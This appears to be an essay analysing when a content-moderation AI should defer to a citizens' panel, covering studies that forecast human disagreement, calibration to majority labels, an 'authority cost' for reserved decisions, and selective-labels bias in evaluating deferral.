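On random samples of 1,000 items, the variance predicted by the best language models had a correlation with the human variance of 0.18 to 0.46, depending on the dataset. Much smaller models that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels did better on four of the five datasets, with correlations of up to 0.55. On the fifth, chatbot preferences, the small models' correlation was 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best language model.

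Step-by-step reasoning brought chat models closer to the human split in 70% of comparisons, on 200 items per dataset where between a third and a half of the labellers were in the minority. But reasoning models beat chat models in only 18% of comparisons, and longer reasoning did not reliably help them. Asking a model to state the split worked far better than asking it ten times for the most likely answer and counting the results.

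Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's output took into account people with different backgrounds. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may predict better.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.4-Nano, judge comments itself instead of forecasting people's judgments. They gave five copies of the model, or *agents*, different priorities: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each agent wrote its reasons and voted to keep or remove a comment. Wawer and Chudziak then measured how similar the reasons were and whether at least four agents agreed. They reasoned that agents that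 give similar reasons but vote differently have probably found a conflict of values, which people should resolve.

They tested this on 1,000 comments from a hate speech collection. The last column shows how much human ratings of the comments varied, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasons | Agents' votes | Comments | Average spread of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | At least four agree | 197 | 0.34 |
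| Similar | At least four agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split three to two | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split three to two | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most where the theory predicts. But the theory also treats comments where the agents gave similar reasons and similar votes as the best candidates for automatic decisions, and people disagreed more about these than about comments where the agents agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 of them, so the difference may be due to chance.

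The combined signal had a correlation of 0.41 with the spread of human ratings, so it accounts for about 17% of the variation. When used to pick out the quarter of comments on which people disagreed most, it had an AUC of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for a signal that measured only how much the agents' reasons differed. Flagging every comment would give an F1 of 0.40. A conventional classifier trained on 200 human-rated comments had an AUC of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.56.

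The improvement over the simpler signal also appeared with two other models, but it disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions. Wawer and Chudziak did not measure how much the results vary from run to run, and the models may have seen the comments in training, because the collection is public.

If the platform sent the panel only comments with similar reasons and split votes, it would send 127 of the 1,000. Even if all 127 were among the 250 or so most disputed comments, the platform would miss nearly half of that group.

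### Asking people where they differ from the AI

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for choosing which matters a platform sends to people. Sending the matters on which the platform expects people to contradict the AI did much worse than a rule that also considers how much each disagreement would change the outcome.

The study covered 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. The system could then obtain human judgements on a few aspects, and it combined these with the model's scores to predict the average score the paper's reviewers had given.

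In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking about an aspect is

(effect of the unpredicted part on the outcome)² × variance of the unpredicted part,

where the unpredicted part is whatever remains of the human judgement after using the AI's scores to predict it. An invented example shows why this can reverse the ranking that the size of the gap would give:

| Aspect | AI's score | Human score | Average gap | Unpredicted variance | Effect of one point on the outcome | Value of asking |
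|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Always 7 | 4 or 10 | 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Clarity | Always 2 above the human's | Varies | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Evidence | Always 7 | 6 or 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Evidence is the most useful thing to ask about. Formatting hardly affects the outcome, and the AI's error on clarity is regular enough to subtract. Choosing questions by the size of the gap would put formatting first and evidence last.

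In the experiment, the system using the competing rule asked about the aspects with the largest predicted gaps between the AI's and the human's scores. When it could ask about two aspects, its predictions were 0.08 to 0.14 points further from the reviewers' average than those made with the rule that used both factors. That difference is large, given that with GPT-5-mini as the AI, using all ten human judgements instead of the AI's scores alone reduced the error from about 0.70 to 0.48. Choosing two or three aspects at random was 0.08 to 0.17 points worse than the two-factor rule, so following predicted disagreement was about as bad as choosing at random. Considering only an aspect's effect on the outcome often did worse than random choice.

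GPT-5-mini's results also show that much of the disagreement between an AI and people may be predictable. It recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference rejected, and its overall scores differed from reviewers' scores by 1.87 points on average. A simple model that learned how GPT-5-mini's ten aspect scores relate to reviewers' scores cut this average error to 0.70 points without consulting anyone.

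This evidence has limits for deferral. Tan and colleagues chose which questions to ask about a paper, not which papers to hand over. The best three aspects (evidence, originality and significance) were the same for every paper, so a fixed list did as well as the learned rule. Another language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and many of those reviews also determined the average score, but most of the improvement remained when the researchers separated the two. Still, the two-factor rule has the same form as ranking posts by severity times reversal probability.

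Variation in people's judgements also gives no information about matters they rarely mention. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed ethics, so the rule never chose that aspect. Tan and colleagues recommend that the conference decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge. Requiring a person to judge ethics took one extra question and barely changed accuracy.

### Why people disagree

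A disagreement score combines cases that call for different responses from a platform. Wawer and Chudziak list value differences, missing context, unclear policies, poor-quality items and rater error as possible causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Example | What a sitting would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of values | Users understand a joke in the same way but differ on whether it should stay | Give a verdict that depends on who sits |
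| Missing context | Some users know that the two people in a quarrel are friends | Settle the matter once the members know |
| Unclear rule | The rule doesn't say whether a single insult is harassment | Choose a reading, which could apply to later posts |
| Careless rating | Some raters click without reading | Reach a nearly unanimous verdict |

One comment that Wawer and Chudziak studied claims that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying everything "we" built. The agents concerned with harm and community norms voted to remove it, those concerned with free expression and the law voted to keep it, and human ratings were far apart (0.82). The disagreement may have come from a conflict between protecting a group and protecting political speech, or from nobody knowing who "these people" were. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method can't distinguish the two, and that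 a model's stated reasons may be rationalizations of a vote it had already produced.

Raters' own inconsistency can account for much of the disagreement between them. In figures Raghu and colleagues cite for tuberculosis diagnosis, radiologists disagree with each other 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. If the figures are comparable and a radiologist's two readings are independent, only 5 of the 25 points come from differences between radiologists, and the other 20 would remain even if they all had the same habits.

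Having few ratings per post also makes it harder to tell disputed posts from undisputed ones. With three ratings per post, a post on which users split 90/10 will show disagreement 27% of the time, and one on which they split 60/40 will look unanimous 28% of the time. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 raters per item. Ni and colleagues included only items with at least two dissenters in their sets of disputed items. If each of five raters clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, an undisputed post will have at least one dissenter 41% of the time, but at least two only 8% of the time.

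Disagreement also depends on what the researchers asked. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish *descriptive* annotation, in which raters give their own view, from *prescriptive* annotation, in which raters apply someone else's rule. "Do you find this post hateful?" is a descriptive question, while "Does this post attack someone because of their religion?" can be a prescriptive one if the guidelines define an attack. Disagreement on the descriptive question is itself a finding, whereas disagreement on the prescriptive one means that someone has made a mistake or the rule has a gap.

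The citizens' panel applies the platform's rule against harassment, so prescriptive ratings are usually the better guide to its verdicts. If half of users find a post offensive but 95% agree that it doesn't break the rule, disagreement is 0.50 on the descriptive question and 0.095 on the prescriptive one. A platform that used the descriptive figure would send the panel a post even though the verdict was almost certain. Descriptive ratings are useful when the rule leaves the panel a choice, as with the ironic insult, because members then have only their own views to go on. The reasoning models that assumed everyone follows the guidelines in the same way were bad at predicting human labels, but that assumption might matter less with a panel that keeps closely to its rule.

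### Calibration to a majority label

An AI is *calibrated* if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually count an answer as right if it matches the majority label. Baan and colleagues (2022) objected to this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*.

Suppose 60% of users would remove each post of a certain kind, so the majority label is always "remove". Ni and colleagues point out that a model that predicts this label with 100% confidence has no calibration error when measured against it, although 40% of users disagree. A model that reports 60% confidence, the true share, looks badly underconfident because its prediction always matches the majority label. Training that reduces this kind of calibration error therefore teaches the model to report confidence that doesn't reflect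 the disagreement.

Comparing the model's whole distribution with the raters' distribution avoids this. According to Khurana and colleagues, Baan and colleagues suggest total variation distance for the comparison. But on a platform with a panel, the AI needs the probability of each verdict, which differs from both the majority label and the raters' distribution. If 60% of raters would remove a post, a randomly drawn panel that votes by simple majority removes it about 75% of the time with 11 members and 98% with 101. The table shows how far each forecast is from the four possible targets.

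| Forecast of removal | Majority label (100%) | Raters (60%) | Panel of 11 (75%) | Panel of 101 (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

With a penalty of 0.10 for convening the panel, an AI that forecasts 100% decides the post alone, and one that forecasts 60% sends it to the panel. Deciding alone is correct if the panel has 101 members, and sending the post is correct if it has 11. Calibration to the majority label is therefore misleading about how people are divided, but nearly right about the verdict of a large panel whose members vote as they would have answered beforehand. If discussion changes their minds, only records of actual verdicts can show whether the AI is calibrated.

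### Which studies used a binding verdict

None of these six studies tested whether predicted disagreement finds the cases where a binding group verdict would reverse the AI. In Raghu and colleagues' study, a group discussed each case, but its consensus was an estimate of a diagnosis. Tan and colleagues used real decisions to accept or reject papers. With the AI's scores and two human judgements per paper, chosen by their own rule, they distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones with an AUC of 0.865 to 0.900. However, they were testing which questions to ask about a paper, and did not try to predict which papers an AI should hand over.

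| Study | What the AI sees | What leads to human input | What the researchers tested against | Binding group verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Photographs of the eye | High predicted disagreement | Individual doctors' grades, and the consensus of three doctors | No |
| Khurana and colleagues | Posts and pairs of sentences | Distance between the AI's confidence and the estimated crowd | Existing labels, mostly majority votes | No |
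| Villate-Castillo and colleagues | Comments | Doubt about toxicity, or a range for disagreement that reaches above a threshold | Majority labels and the split among ten or more raters | No |
| Ni and colleagues | Posts and chatbot answers | None tested, only forecasts of disagreement | The split among human labellers | No |
| Wawer and Chudziak | Comments | The pattern of five agents' votes and reasons | The spread of human ratings | No |
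| Tan and colleagues | Conference papers | Effect on the outcome times unpredicted variance | Average reviewer score, then acceptance or rejection | Only in the second test, and not for choosing cases |

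## Contestedness as a reason to defer apart from error

The studies in the previous section all looked for cases where an AI's answer would be wrong or doubtful. But some users would want the citizens' panel to decide certain posts even if the AI could predict every verdict, because they think a divided community should settle these questions itself. A perfect forecast brings the reversal probability to zero, so the loss needs another term to represent their view.

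### The authority cost

The *authority cost*, λ(x), is the loss from the AI deciding a case that belongs to the procedure, even when it decides as the procedure would have. Like c, it is a fraction of the cost of one wrong decision, and it can differ from case to case. The loss for one case becomes

loss = 1[AI decides] × (1[AI's answer ≠ V] + λ(x)) + 1[AI defers] × c.

The AI should therefore defer when

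reversal probability + λ(x) > c.

Suppose panels nearly always keep posts containing a certain religious slogan. The AI forecasts a 98% chance that the panel would keep the next such post, and c = 0.10.

| λ | Reversal probability | Loss if the AI decides | Loss if the panel sits | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | decide |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.10 | decide |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 | defer |
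| 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | defer |

A λ below c only makes the AI more cautious. At λ = 0.05, it needs a forecast of 95% instead of 90% before it decides alone. When λ is above c, the AI sends the post to the panel however predictable the verdict is, as the last row shows.

The same thing happens in training. With λ included, the weight on deferral in Mozannar and Sontag's general surrogate is 1 + λ − c, and the AI defers when this weight exceeds its highest forecast. No forecast can exceed 1, so once λ is above c, the AI defers whatever the past verdicts were. The learned rule becomes a fixed list of reserved matters. The AI may still have to recognise that a post contains the slogan, but someone else has to put the slogan on the list. The AI can't learn what belongs on the list from verdicts, because a sitting produces only "keep" or "remove" and doesn't record whether users would have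 minded the AI deciding.

US administrative law already limits how Congress can delegate decisions to government agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. Caputo (2025) draws on this law in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* to suggest that people might similarly reserve some decisions about AI for themselves, such as the thresholds for critical risks, or allow AI to make them only under significant human instruction and oversight.

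He also describes an intermediate arrangement where an AI does the research and proposes a threshold, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it. A panel could also approve the AI's proposals in batches. If one sitting covers 20 posts, the convening cost per post is 0.005, so even a λ of 0.01 would justify convening the panel. But members who get through 20 proposals in the time of one discussion may approve them without properly considering each one.

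Reserved matters also use up sittings. If the platform can hold 200 sittings a month and 150 posts contain the slogan, only 50 sittings remain for posts on which the panel might reverse the AI.

### Who is owed a say

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues against letting courts strike down laws that a legislature has passed. He separates *outcome-related* reasons for letting a particular body decide, such as its skill at reaching good decisions, from *process-related* reasons, which concern who is entitled to take part. In the deferral rule, the reversal probability reflects outcome-related reasons and λ reflects process-related ones. Waldron assumes a society with working institutions and a general commitment to rights, whose members disagree about what those rights are. He argues that these people are owed an equal say in settling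 their disagreement.

Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, holds that people have a fundamental interest in having their judgments about justice and the common good respected when they disagree, which gives a reason to defer apart from error. An AI that correctly predicts a user's judgment can give it weight in the forecast, but that is arguably less than respecting it, because the user never gets to argue with anyone. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, bases the case for democracy on social equality rather than on giving people what they want. On this view, even a perfect forecast of what users want would not be enough, because the engineers who run the forecaster would have a power over the other users that those users don't have over them.

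These arguments less clearly favour a panel of eleven, since most users don't sit on it. *Rights Minipublics and Judicial Review* argues that Waldron's premises support having ordinary citizens, chosen by lottery, deliberate and vote on which reasonable interpretation of a basic political right becomes law. How much of a say each person gets depends on the size of the pool. Two hundred sittings a month have 2,200 seats, so the average user would sit about five times a year in a pool of 5,000, but only once in about 190 years in a pool of five million. In a large pool, a panel can offer nearly everyone at most an equal chance of a say.

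The arguments also apply only to disagreements about what people owe each other, such as whether a religious slogan counts as harassment. A dispute over whether a joke about a goalkeeper went too far usually involves little or no such disagreement. Waldron's and Christiano's arguments therefore support a high λ for some kinds of post but give little reason for one on the rest.

### Losers' consent

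Another argument is that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they took part in making it. Political scientists call this acceptance *losers' consent*. If it is weaker when an AI decides, users may ignore the platform's rules or leave, even if the AI decides exactly as the panel would have.

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested two ways of strengthening losers' consent. They recruited 181 people online and had them vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. Each participant then saw a simulated decision, which always went against their vote.

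The experiment varied two things. About half of the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives, work and opinions. About half, chosen separately, saw a chart that placed other participants by how much a language model expected them to support the proposal, and could click on a person to hear that person's recorded experiences. Some participants therefore had both, one or neither.

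| Outcome | Effect of the chart | Effect of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | not significant |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | not significant |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | not significant |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The effects are measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and they apply to people who had only the chart or only the interview. The evidence for the chart's effects on willingness to abide and on feeling heard is weaker (p = 0.06 for each). Participants who saw the chart said they had learned more, but their support for the policies didn't measurably change.

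The chart raised trust by about 0.18 among people who had also done the interview, compared with about 0.71 among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, giving people a say can make it harder for them to accept a loss.

All four groups in the study voted, so it doesn't compare taking part with not taking part, and no group faced a decision that an AI made alone. The strongest effects came from seeing how others voted and why, which a platform could show to users no matter who decides. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers chose which ones each participant saw to make the support shown in the chart match the decision. Supporters of the higher minimum wage therefore saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real, and one said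 that hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles were genuine.

A platform could therefore win acceptance without giving anyone a real say, which is a problem for anyone who wants to set λ by surveying trust. If λ exists because users are owed a say, showing them a reassuring chart doesn't reduce λ, even if it raises their trust.

If λ instead represents the practical consequences of resentment, the platform can estimate it. Suppose 30% of users who lose before the AI demand a sitting, and this is the only consequence. Each AI decision against a user then adds 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 to the loss. Even if every loser appealed, the added loss would be 0.10, the same as c. Appeals alone can therefore never put a matter on the reserved list. To reserve one because of resentment, the platform would need evidence of further harm, such as users leaving. In Germann and colleagues' experiments,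 people accepted unwelcome decisions more readily after a mini-public had taken part. This suggests there is some further harm, but the experiments don't show how large it is.

### The right to a human decision

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) ask why a sophisticated AI process that captures people's political preferences should not replace voting. One of their answers is that voting is transparent. Voters decide for themselves how to express their preference, and everybody can see that each vote counts once. A language model that infers preferences from what people write weights those preferences in ways nobody can easily inspect, so people can't verify that it treated them equally.

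Revel and Pénigaud also argue that a language model can't answer for its decisions. It can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, whereas a judge or an elected official can be at fault for misapplying a principle that means something to them. They connect this to the emerging idea of a right to a human decision, and conclude that AI summaries of public opinion should inform decisions but never bind people.

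The transparency objection is weaker against an AI that forecasts one panel's verdicts. The platform can publish the forecasts, have the panel decide a random sample of posts, and show users how often the forecasts match the verdicts. Accountability is harder to assess. Panel members who vote in secret don't answer individually for a verdict either, and the company that runs the AI can still be responsible for what it does.

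A right to a human decision also doesn't support the panel in particular, since one paid moderator would satisfy it and costs far less than eleven deliberating members. A finite λ also represents such a right badly. If λ is 0.15 and the convening cost c rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the AI goes back to deciding posts with a reversal probability of 0.02. People who believe they have a right to a human decision would hardly accept losing it because panel members became more expensive. They would want the matter on the reserved list whatever c is.

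### If the outcome is the same

Users who care only about which posts stay up can reply that they lose nothing when the outcome is predicted correctly. With a reversal probability of 0.02, the platform needs about 50 sittings to change one decision, and at c = 0.10 those sittings are as bad as five wrong decisions. Rawls's requirement that people actually carry out the procedure is a weak answer to these users.

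They can add that real procedures leave most people out. According to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), 1,703 of the 14,310 people eligible for a vote in Aarau, Switzerland, took part, or about 12%. The paper considers whether AI representatives could make up for such low turnout, but concludes that nothing can replace participation. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a system in which each citizen controls a personal AI agent that could vote on their behalf. Such a system might count far more opinions than a panel of eleven people.

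However, the forecasts may be less accurate for some people than for others. In the same study, language models predicted preferences more accurately for people who were younger, liberal or more educated. Errors that lean one way can also change a result even if most individual predictions are right. Suppose that 52% of users favour keeping a post and a model predicts 90% of their votes correctly, but all its errors turn "keep" into "remove". The predicted vote would then be only 42% in favour. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, studied predicted votes in four consultations with more than 90,000 participants. They found that accuracy on individual votes isn't enough, because predicted votes can amplify, suppress or reorder support for different positions.

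These findings show that correct predictions are harder to make than they seem, which the reversal probability already accounts for. They don't refute the claim that a correct prediction loses nothing.

Supporters of λ could better reply that users can agree to be predicted. The panel might rule in one sitting that the AI can decide slogan posts as long as its verdicts match the panel's in 95% of audits. The panel would then have exercised its authority over these posts, so there would be little reason for a λ above zero. But the panel must be able to withdraw this permission. Revel and Pénigaud warn that people may feel unqualified to resist the judgment of a system they regard as superintelligent, and their permission would then be unconditional. The case for λ is therefore strongest where nobody has delegated the decision or where people couldn't realistically take the delegation back.

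### Cheaper stand-ins for agreement

*Contractualism* is the view that the right way to treat people is the way they would agree to under fair conditions. Getting everyone affected to negotiate is usually impractical. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose that an AI should use less demanding ways to approximate such an agreement, and choose between them according to the effort they take and what is at stake. An AI could follow a rule that people agreed on earlier, simulate the bargain that the affected people would strike, or bring them together to negotiate.

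In their formula, the AI chooses the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of the method).

The product, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, is zero if even one person gains nothing. Suppose that two users are affected, and three methods give these made-up results:

| Method | Gain to each user | Cost | Net value | Net value if all gains double |
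|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an existing rule | 2 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 15.9 |
| Simulate a bargain | 3 | 1 | 8 | 35 |
| Hold a real negotiation | 3.1 | 3 | 6.6 | 35.4 |

The AI simulates the bargain at the lower stakes and calls a real negotiation at the higher ones. It chooses negotiation only because it leads to slightly better terms, since the formula includes no value for taking part (λ = 0 in the deferral rule).

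Levine and colleagues say that actual bargaining becomes particularly important in novel situations where several parties need a definitive agreement. Novelty fits the formula, because simulations are less reliable in unfamiliar cases. The need for a definitive agreement fits less easily, because it seems to be a reason to have people actually agree, which is much closer to an authority cost.

They tested the idea on 240 invented cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can contact. Breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved in half of the cases and only the rule-breaker in the other half, where following the rule and simulating a bargain led to the same answer. Language models prompted to apply rules did well when only the rule-breaker would benefit and poorly when everyone would. Models prompted to simulate a bargain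 were nearly perfect but produced the longest outputs. Models prompted to pick a method according to the stakes and how unusual the case was had high accuracy and outputs of intermediate length.

The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what they thought an ideal bargain would produce. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow instructions to reason about bargains, but not that the affected people would have agreed with the result. In another of their examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have consented to a late New Year's Eve party. An AI that knew this could justify an exception. Because the neighbours actually consented, the example doesn't support acting on a forecast of their consent.

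### Testing disagreement as a measure of λ

If users' division is the reason for λ, a platform might try to calculate λ from it. *Contestedness* is how far people are divided over a case and care about the division. Disagreement, 2p(1 − p), measures only the first part, but it is the part that is easiest to estimate. Suppose the platform sets

λ = 0.4 × disagreement.

With c = 0.10, the formula puts a post on the reserved list if disagreement is above 0.25, meaning that fewer than about 85% of users are on the larger side. Four cases show where the formula fails.

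| Case | Larger side | Disagreement | λ | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial but divisive question | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | panel |
| Near-unanimous burden on a minority | 97% | 0.058 | 0.023 | AI |
| Ordinary insult, before a campaign | 90% | 0.18 | 0.072 | AI |
| The same insult, after a campaign | 85% | 0.256 | 0.103 | panel |
| Objection by a very small group | 99.8% | 0.004 | 0.002 | AI |

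The trivial question might be whether calling someone a "muppet" is too rude. Users are split evenly, but few would remember the outcome the next day. If a reversal is only a tenth as bad as an ordinary wrong decision, the reversal part of the rule is at most 0.05, and the AI should decide. But the formula adds 0.20, so the post goes to the panel.

In the second case, 97% of users want to remove posts containing a minority's customary greeting. Under the formula, the AI may remove them all, although the decision matters a great deal to the other 3%. A sitting would hardly help them, because a randomly drawn panel of eleven has only a 28% chance of including any of them, and they would probably be outvoted. Kazeev and Phan's objection to negotiated standards applies here too. This decision may lie outside the range that a vote can settle, in which case it has a correct answer in the ordinary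 sense. Waldron's argument assumes a general commitment to rights, and he gives separate treatment to societies where his assumptions fail. A low disagreement score doesn't distinguish a harmless decision from one that a majority imposes on people who can't outvote it.

The third case is manipulation. Of 1,000 users who rated an insult, 900 want it removed. The author's friends create 60 accounts that all vote to keep it, which lowers the share for removal to 85% and puts the post on the reserved list. The panel, drawn from genuine users, will almost certainly remove it. But if posts stay up until the panel sits, the friends have delayed the removal, and if they do this to 200 posts, they have taken up the panel's time for a month. A platform that wants to avoid convening its panel can cheat in the opposite direction by collecting ratings only from users who tend to agree with each other.

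In the last case, 200 of a platform's 100,000 users are deaf, and the AI removes a phrase they use among themselves, because other users read it as mockery. Even if all 200 object, disagreement is only 0.004. If the platform asks 12 random users, there is a 2% chance that at least one of them is deaf, so it will probably record no disagreement.

### Whose answers count

Disagreement also depends on who answers. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each rater in a set would score a comment for toxicity. The operator fills the twelve seats of a jury by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this 100 times with different raters and takes the median result.

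Eighteen moderators from sites such as Reddit and Discord designed juries for an imaginary platform, and 16 of the designs were usable. The raters who labeled the original data were 74% White. The moderators' juries gave non-White people 2.9 times as much representation as the original data did, and non-binary people 31.5 times as much. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions about what was toxic.

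The choice of jurors can't explain the whole 13.6%, because the comparison was with a classifier rather than another jury. Gordon and colleagues' model also predicted the average score of the existing raters better than the classifier did, so some decisions would probably have changed even with the same mix of raters. The predicted jurors also don't discuss anything with each other. Still, the juries tended to change decisions on comments that divided people. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 46.4% of the time when the jury changed the decision and 37.2% when it didn't.

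Suppose that 10% of White users and 80% of other users consider a post harassment. The formula then gives a different λ for each mix of raters:

| Raters | Share who see harassment | Disagreement | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All White | 10% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 74% White | 28% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Half White | 45% | 0.495 | 0.20 |

With c = 0.10, the post is a reserved matter for the second and third groups of raters but not for the first. Whoever picks the raters therefore partly decides what the AI may decide alone. Gordon and colleagues leave open how a platform should choose which comments to send to a jury, but they recommend publishing the composition of any jury. The same advice applies to the people whose ratings determine λ.

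Their system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average score is above 1, and raters from group A give it 0.8 while raters from group B give it 1.4. A jury of eight from A and four from B averages 1, so the comment isn't toxic. Replacing one A with one B raises the average to 1.05, which makes the comment toxic. A platform could use this to find posts whose outcome depends on who is on the jury, which an overall disagreement score doesn't show.

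### What a better measure would record

A measure that handled all four cases would need to record at least three things that the vote share leaves out.

One is intensity, meaning how much people care. Users can exaggerate in a survey, so the platform might give each established user a few requests per year for a sitting, which they would have to save for what matters to them. Few people would use one on "muppet", and 60 new accounts would have none. An organised group of established users could still pool their requests, but doing so would use them up.

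Another consideration is who bears the burden of a decision. The platform could ask the people whom the decision restricts or exposes to abuse, and report their answers separately. It would then find 3% opposition to the ban on the greeting overall, and perhaps 95% among the people who use it. Ten of the 16 moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study did something similar by giving more seats to groups that the sample comments targeted. This doesn't mean that the people affected should always win, since removing threats also burdens the people who post them.

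The platform should also record whether it can undo the decision. If it can restore a removed post within a day, the AI can decide first and the panel can meet only if an affected user asks. If 5% of decisions lead to a request, the expected convening cost falls from 0.10 to 0.005 per post. Some users will be too tired or intimidated to ask, so the platform should check who does. But restoring an invitation to a Saturday demonstration on Sunday is no use, so for decisions like that, a say is worth having only beforehand. Reversibility also affects the severity weight s. But s multiplies the reversal probability, so it has no effect when the AI's forecast is perfect, whereas λ still does.

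Turning these three measurements into a value of λ requires a judgment about how much each one matters. If the platform made that judgment, it would be deciding how much power to keep for its own AI. As with severity weights, the panel could draw up the reserved list in a separate sitting, ideally after hearing from the users who bear the burdens. Caputo points to the American practice in which an agency notifies the people a rule would affect and takes their comments before adopting it. Users who think that a correct forecast loses nothing could also comment and ask for an empty list.

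## Learning from verdicts that exist only for deferred cases

The panel rules on every post on the reserved list and every post where the AI is unsure of the verdict. The AI decides the rest alone, and nobody learns how the panel would have ruled on them. The platform can therefore check the reversal probability for posts the panel ruled on, but not for those where it was low enough for the AI to act alone.

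This is an example of the *selective labels* problem, where an earlier decision determines which cases ever get a label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for the hearing only if the judge releases them, and the released defendants are not a random sample, because the judge picked them. Medicine has an older name for a closely related problem, *verification bias*, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Suppose a quick test flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and the hospital gives the definitive test only to those 100. If 80 of them are ill, the quick test seems to have caught every case. But if 40 of the other 900 are also ill, it caught only 80 of 120 cases.

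D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data from the system it should improve on. On the platform, the AI is already part of that system, so each version determines the evidence engineers will use to judge the next one. But the platform can convene the panel on any post for only the cost of convening it, whereas a court can't release defendants at random to see who comes back without putting the public at risk.

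### Which posts reach the panel

Legal scholars have the same problem with trials, because many disputes settle before a court rules on them. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that go to trial are mostly the close ones. Klerman and Lee (2025) explain the model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Each dispute is a point on a line, as is the legal standard. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further right the dispute lies, and the plaintiff wins if it lies to the right of the standard. Each party estimates the dispute's position with some error and uses the estimate to work out the probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial if the plaintiff's probability exceeds the defendant's by more than the extra cost of a trial divided by the damages.

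The same error matters much more near the standard. Suppose the defendant's estimate lies one standard deviation to the left of the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly at the standard, the plaintiff puts the chance of a plaintiff win at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations to the left of the standard, the chances are about 2% and 0.1%. If a trial adds costs equal to 10% of the damages, the parties go to court in the first case and settle in the second.

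Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this in the data, but a lot of support for the underlying claim that tried cases aren't typical. Cases that go to trial aren't always the close ones. If defendants know more than plaintiffs, the defendants who expect to lose will settle and leave the weaker claims for trial. In a study of medical malpractice claims, 10% of the claims that involved a real error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't.

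The most direct evidence comes from private criminal prosecutions in the thirteenth century. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 82% of unsettled cases and 37% of settled ones. A forecaster trained only on the unsettled cases would have overestimated the rate of guilty verdicts in settled cases by 45 percentage points.

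The AI's rule is designed to send close posts to the panel. Suppose that in one month the AI sends 300 posts and decides 9,700 alone. It records its best guess on each of the 300, and the panel contradicts 105 of these guesses, or 35%. If the platform applied that rate to the other 9,700 posts, it would expect 3,395 reversals, which is far too many because the AI picked the 300 for being hard. If the platform instead counted the absence of reversals on the 9,700 as agreement, it would expect none.

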